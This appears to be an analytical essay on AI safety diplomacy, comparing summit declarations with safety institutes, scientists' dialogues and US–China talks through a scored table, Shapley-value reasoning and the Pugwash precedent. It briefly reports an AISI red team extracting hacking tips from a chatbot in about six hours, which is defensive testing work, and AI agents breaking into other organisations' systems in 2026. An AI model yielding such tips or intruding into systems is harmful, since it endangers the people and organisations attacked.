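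Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the number of unofficial (Track 2) dialogues had grown since Bletchley. They also recommend topics for future talks, so by 2026 officials who wanted an agenda had suggestions to draw on.

The London statement looks like the best evidence. In it, four weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing, leading Chinese and Western scientists asked China and the United States in particular to keep dangerous cyber and biological capabilities away from non-state groups. After the summit, Bessent described the purpose of the talks in nearly the same way, as stopping powerful models from spreading "to non-state actors".

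But a simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the scientists and the officials were probably both reacting to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in early April. Governments around the world were already alarmed when the scientists met. Carnegie Endowment (2026), written just before the Beijing summit, cited the vulnerabilities that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found as a reason to talk, and mentioned Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. Bessent could have reached that concern without the scientists' statement.

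The long gap in official talks also suggests that contact between scientists is not enough to bring governments together. Between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit, IDAIS held three meetings, and hundreds of researchers met in Singapore, Shanghai and elsewhere. Yet Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

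Contact did not reliably create trust either. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has taken part in many discussions with American scholars. In News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), he says that many Chinese scholars doubt their counterparts' intentions, and that some in the security and defence communities see talk of safety as a trap to slow China down. Jiang himself supports continued talks. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes.

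Domestic politics may also explain the American overture. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times called it a manoeuvre before the midterm elections in early November, and predicted that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious afterwards. He was partly right. The American government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips on 16 November, but Trump still discussed AI with Xi three days later.

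The two governments' earlier behaviour helps to separate these explanations. Prominent Chinese experts were asking for official talks before Mythos existed, so China may have been ready by the start of 2026, whereas the American government changed its position. It was still hostile to global governance in July, when it sent only a working-level adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and growth, to the UN's dialogue in Geneva, according to Brookings. Yet its treasury secretary was willing to negotiate directly with China about dangerous models. Mythos explains that combination much better than three years of scientists' meetings do, because it frightened officials who had no interest in a common science of safety.

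The experts more plausibly influenced what the governments discussed. On 12 May, the day before Trump reached Beijing, Xiao urged the two countries to avoid a sweeping agreement and work on narrow problems, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested building on the understanding about nuclear weapons. By November the governments had agreed to set up an incident channel and had extended the principle of human control to major military operations. Officials could have thought of both without help, since crisis hotlines date from the Cold War and the governments had already reached the nuclear understanding themselves. No official has publicly credited the scientists. Still, when the frightened governments wanted a modest agreement, experts on both sides had proposals ready that were familiar to each government.

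## Whether side arrangements have mattered more than declarations

Side arrangements have done more than the summit declarations to get AI models tested and their flaws fixed, mainly because Britain, and to a lesser extent the United States, paid people to do the work. The declarations reached more governments. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, but no institute or network includes both countries. It is hard to weigh a broad but vague agreement against a narrow but practical one, and just as hard to judge how much credit the summits deserve for institutes that governments might have founded anyway.

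### Six tests

A communiqué, a laboratory and a scientists' meeting are very different things, but the same six questions apply to all of them:

- Did it need the summit? It passes if it would probably not have happened, or only much later, without one.
- Did it get money and staff? A budget or named employees count, but a promise to find resources does not.
- Did it change a decision? A government or developer must have done something it would not otherwise have done, such as repairing a flaw or passing a law.
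- Did it survive a change of government? It passes fully only if its purpose survived along with its office.
- Does it include the countries and companies that matter? For frontier AI, these are at least the United States, China and the leading developers.
- Can outsiders check it? They need published results or documents to compare with the promise.

"Unknown" in the table means that no public evidence settles the question.

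| Case | Needed the summit | Money and staff | Changed a decision | Survived a change of government | Includes those who matter | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Yes: governments wrote them for it | No: no text gave money to safety | Unknown: no decision traced to a text alone | Partly: the US refused in Paris, then signed a weaker text | Partly: the US and China at two of four; no companies | Partly: public texts, few deadlines |
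| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Partly: three firms already had policies | Unknown: no figures published | Yes: several firms published frameworks by the deadline | Partly: firms can rewrite their thresholds | Partly: leading US firms, few Chinese ones | Yes: public documents with a due date |
| AISI | Partly: its taskforce and money came first | Yes: over 100 technical staff | Yes: developers repaired flaws it found | Yes: three prime ministers from two parties | Partly: American developers, by consent | Partly: some results published |
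| CAISI | Partly: Biden's order came first | Partly: about $10 million a year | Yes: OpenAI repaired two flaws | Partly: testing survived, the mission changed | Partly: five American developers | Partly: few results on American models |
| Other institutes | Partly: likely for Japan, doubtful for Singapore | Partly: mostly small budgets | Unknown: no clear public case | Yes: South Korea's outlasted President Yoon | Partly: little access to unreleased models | Partly: staff numbers often missing |
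| The Network | Yes: it grew out of the Seoul statement | No: no common budget | Unknown: no public case | Partly: the US stayed, "safety" went | Partly: no China, no companies | Partly: methods public, some models unnamed |
| Bilateral agreements | Unknown: signed between summits | Partly: members use their own staff | Unknown: effects of joint tests unpublished | Partly: contact continued, access was interrupted | Partly: Britain and the US, without China | Partly: texts public, exchanges private |
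| Alignment Project | No: AISI began it between summits | Yes: £27 million for 60 projects | Unknown: too early | Partly: grants continue, second round postponed | Partly: American firms, no Chinese funder | Partly: most funders' shares unpublished |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes: governments requested it at Bletchley | Yes: a secretariat of 14 | Partly: lawmakers have used it | Partly: the US withdrew its name | Partly: China and firms take part | Partly: text public, reviewers' comments private |
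| Scientists' meetings | No: the best-known series began before Bletchley | Unknown: no budgets found | Unknown: no named policy | Yes: they continued under Trump | Partly: both countries' scientists, no governments bound | Partly: statements public, talks private |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because the tests overlap and some matter more than others. A body without staff can hardly change a developer's decision, so one that fails the test on money will probably fail the one on decisions too. Staff and money are also only a means to an end. Japan's institute had a larger budget but could not yet test models on its own.

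The International AI Safety Report is rated "partly" for its effect on decisions because of an account, published by Brookings, of a private forum in July 2026. Brookings writes that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report. Participants also said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the same text has influenced legislation in both leading AI countries, which no declaration is known to have done. However, the evidence is second-hand and the participants were anonymous. Lawmakers may also have borrowed the categories but decided to legislate for other reasons.

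### Who gets the credit for an institute

The American institute is a good case for working out what a summit caused. President Biden's executive order gave it work to do, Vice President Harris announced it as the Bletchley summit opened, Congress funded it, and the leaders in Seoul later praised such institutes. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the institute among Bletchley's results.

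Even without the Bletchley summit, Biden's order would have required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. The office that did this work might have had a different name, opened later and lacked a British partner. This comparison suggests that the summit influenced the timing and foreign contacts of NIST's AI safety institute much more than its research.

If the summit had gone ahead without Biden's order, Harris could still have announced an institute, but it would have had far less to do, so most of the credit moves to Biden. Without the money from Congress, NIST could have lent the institute a few people and little else, which moves the credit to Congress. The Seoul Declaration gets no credit for the founding, since the institute already had a director when leaders praised it, but it may deserve some for the institute's later work with the Network.

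Another possibility is that the Americans wanted an institute to match the one Britain had announced a few days earlier. In that case, the American institute resulted from a British side arrangement, not from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley.

These answers can't simply be added together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the order and the money would together have produced 80% of the institute's work, neither would have produced anything without the other, and the summit added the remaining 20%. Removing either the order or the money would lose 100% of the work, and removing the summit would lose 20%, so the three shares of credit add up to 220%.

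Economists use the Shapley value to make such shares add up to 100%. The method adds the three causes one at a time, in every possible sequence, and averages how much each contributes when added. The summit contributes its 20% only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the sequences, so its share is about 6.7%. The order and the money get about 46.7% each.

Both figures for the summit are right, but they have different uses. A minister deciding whether to hold another summit should use the 20%, because the order and the budget exist either way. A historian dividing the credit for the institute might prefer the 6.7%.

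The sum can also be too low. The Biden administration had its own reasons to found an institute, and it also wanted something to announce in London. If either motive would have been enough on its own, the institute would still have been founded without the other, so both score zero even though at least one of them was the cause.

The cause of Prime Minister Burnham's warning about AI on 30 November 2026 is similarly uncertain. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that the writer Tom Ough credited it to both AISI's letter and a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The published letter can't explain Burnham's plan to put AI at the centre of the G20, which was already public in October. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham himself asked AISI to publish the letter, and that he spoke privately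 with AISI and the heads of AI companies in the days before the warning. Those conversations may well have changed his mind about how urgent the problem was, but so may the attack, which had forced his government to take services offline.

### The successes that became public

People who organise private meetings have an incentive to talk about the ones that worked. If five out of 100 such meetings lead to a change in policy, the true success rate is 5%. But if the participants publicise four of the five successes and only five of the 95 failures, outsiders hear of nine meetings and conclude that 44% succeeded.

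Declarations don't benefit from this bias, because governments publish them whether or not anything follows. Anyone can see that ministers promised in Seoul to work out risk thresholds and presented none in Paris. A side meeting that ended with a similar promise, later neglected, would probably leave no trace. Comparing the known side arrangements with all the declarations is therefore biased against the declarations.

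For the institutes, the bias may run the other way. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and a developer that repairs a serious flaw may prefer to keep it secret. AISI may have prevented harm that it can't mention, or sent companies many reports that they ignored, without the public knowing of either.

Without some record of results, nobody can calculate a success rate for AISI's reports to developers or for unofficial dialogues, but this problem would be fairly easy to reduce. AISI could publish each year how many flaws it reported to developers and how many they repaired before release, without naming a company or describing a flaw. Organisers of unofficial dialogues could write down their requests at the time and publish an account of each one two years later, including those that failed.

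### Soft law and informal organisations

Governments had turned to informal cooperation long before the AI summits. Manulak and Snidal report in *The Supply of Informal International Governance* that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations has grown from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. This growth shows that governments like informal bodies, but not that those bodies achieve more, since a body that is easy to set up may also do little.

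Legal scholars rate an agreement as hard or soft by how strongly it binds, how exact it is, and whether the parties let an outside body interpret or enforce it. The Bletchley Declaration is soft in all three respects. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much more exact but equally unenforceable. The EU's AI Act is binding and enforceable, though it left many details to a later code of practice. Governments can agree on a soft text faster, give up less control, and change it as they learn, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the next models will be able to do.

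Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, examine when states choose an informal body. They define one as a group of states that share an expectation about its purpose without a binding agreement and meet regularly without an independent secretariat. The G20 is an example. So is the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for stopping shipments of dangerous weapons, which Vabulas and Snidal (2020) mention.

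By these definitions, the AI summits are closer to a series of conferences. Each host provides a secretariat from its own officials and draws up its own guest list, so the number of endorsements has varied a good deal between summits. The Network has fixed members, but they are technical offices, and Vabulas and Snidal reserve their term for contacts between ministers or heads of government. Neither the summits nor the Network quite fits, so Vabulas and Snidal's findings apply to them only loosely.

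The theory is still useful. When governments are unsure of the facts and of each other's intentions, an informal body can complement a formal one by letting them test a solution easily before the formal body adopts it. An informal body can also replace a formal one when governments want speed, flexibility or weaker enforcement. Some informal bodies become more formal over time. The GATT, which set rules for world trade, worked without its own secretariat for 47 years before the World Trade Organization took over. Others stay informal because a member uses them to prevent a stronger arrangement.

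The Basel Committee, one of their examples, shows where the comparison with AI fails. Its members agree on banking standards that have no legal force, and each country's authorities are expected to apply them at home. This can work because those authorities already supervise the banks. Most members of the Network have no comparable power over AI developers, and most leading developers are in one country. Forty-seven years would also be a long wait in AI, where AISI measures progress in months.

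The Network has something in common with the bodies described in *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024). The paper distinguishes making a decision together from handing it to an international organisation, two things that scholars often confuse. States can decide together without handing over the decision or taking on a legal duty. The Network's members did this when they agreed on advice for evaluators and published their remaining disagreements as open questions. But they pooled only decisions about methods, and no member has let the others help decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

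Soft agreements can also hinder hard ones. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats the two as possible antagonists, especially when powerful states disagree about who should gain, as well as alternatives and complements. Australia may be a domestic example. Its safety institute replaced an advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory rules, which may have made those rules less likely even if the institute is useful.

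### The Pugwash precedent

The best-known precedent for the AI scientists' dialogues is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957, and the meetings became a regular series. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced the conferences' influence on Soviet policy.

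In 1962 American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations that would record underground explosions, so that each country could check whether the other was obeying a ban on nuclear tests. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

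They may have had more success with missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that defences would only drive each side to build more missiles. Premier Alexei Kosygin still defended such systems when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967, but five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited them. Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit. A sceptic can reply that the cost and poor performance of the defences were reason enough to give them up.

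Evangelista also found that the Soviet and American political systems responded differently. Few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but someone who persuaded it could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach officials more easily, but then had to compete with Congress, the armed forces and public opinion. Something similar may be true of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants met senior officials in China. This access could prove valuable, or it could disappear when one official retires.

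The comparison is weak in two respects. First, distant instruments can detect an underground explosion, but a company can train a dangerous model without giving outsiders any such signal. Second, Pugwash scientists worked mostly for universities, academies or governments. Much of today's expertise belongs to competing companies, whose researchers can't discuss their best methods with colleagues elsewhere.

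Pugwash does show the risk of judging talks too early. Its missile defence discussions would have looked like a failure in 1967. The AI dialogues are only three years old, so the absence of a known effect is weak evidence against them. It is not evidence for them either, and Pugwash may be an unusual case, since historians probably chose to study it partly because it became famous.

### Four answers

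Allen and Adamson come closest to arguing that side arrangements have mattered more than declarations. They call the Bletchley Declaration the summit's most significant diplomatic outcome, but they describe the new institutes and the scientific report as more tangible. They also treat the growing number of institutes as one of Seoul's main achievements. Work at AISI supports their view. Xander Davies leads a team there that attacks models to find their weaknesses, and a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the companies, which, in Davies's words, "actually strengthen their system with us".

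This is a strong argument for AISI but a much weaker one for side arrangements in general. Allen and Adamson expected governments' capacity for AI safety to "increase dramatically" as more institutes opened, but most of the institutes remained small. Good relations also don't guarantee access. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (July 2026) described how Britain had long expected its closeness to Washington to secure access to frontier technology. Two months later, the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

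Burnham's support for declarations is notable because Britain already has the best-funded institute in the world. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants to secure human control "at every level" of AI development and to have the G20 sign his "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The British institute can show that a model is dangerous, but it has no authority to tell another country's government what to do about it. If that government had signed the compact, Britain could at least point to its commitments. Vabulas and Snidal point out that governments that break a public promise may also find it harder to get the next agreement.

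*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) also argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only with the support of the United States and China. Getting that support is the main difficulty with Burnham's plan. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the United States signed in New Delhi after the hosts asked for very little. Burnham could probably get an American signature by weakening the compact until it authorised nothing new.

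A third answer is that side arrangements and declarations depend on each other. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) discusses a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The statement was "just a call to action", but Chatham House thought it might be a sign that these countries were building the tools and networks they need to coordinate. The preparations for the Manchester Compact follow the same logic. AISI is supposed to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, so that the leaders have something specific to discuss. If they adopt the standards, the testers will have a mandate for their work.

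The view that side arrangements depended on declarations is attractive, partly because almost any result can be made to fit it. It would be wrong if institutes did equally well without declarations, and some evidence suggests that they do. Britain funded its taskforce before there was a declaration, and Germany founded its institute after a dangerous product appeared, two years after praising such institutes in Seoul. The Network depended more clearly on a declaration, since officials built it from a statement that leaders had attached to theirs. Governments seem to need a political text more when they cooperate with each other than when they set up national institutes.

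Others doubt that either channel matters much without binding law. The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau made this point about the Paris Call. The opinion piece in LabourList goes further and proposes a law that would make it illegal to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people, with AISI as the regulator. Both the institutes and the declarations rely on consent, which developers and governments are most likely to refuse when the stakes are highest. A company facing a fine or a ban couldn't opt out of testing just because it was inconvenient.

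Turning AISI into the regulator would have a drawback, however. A Tony Blair Institute report, whose authors included Jakob Mökander, Helen Margetts and Robert Trager, urged the government not to do so and to make the institute an independent scientific body instead, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. A separate regulator would avoid this problem. The claim that nothing else matters without law is also too strong, because developers have fixed flaws that no law required them to fix, and California's law built on safety frameworks that companies had first published voluntarily.

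Binding international law may also be out of reach for now. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that global coordination may become possible only after a crisis, and recommends that governments prepare for one. The summer of 2026 was a small test of this idea. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step created a binding rule, so either the crisis was too small or fear alone is not enough to produce one.
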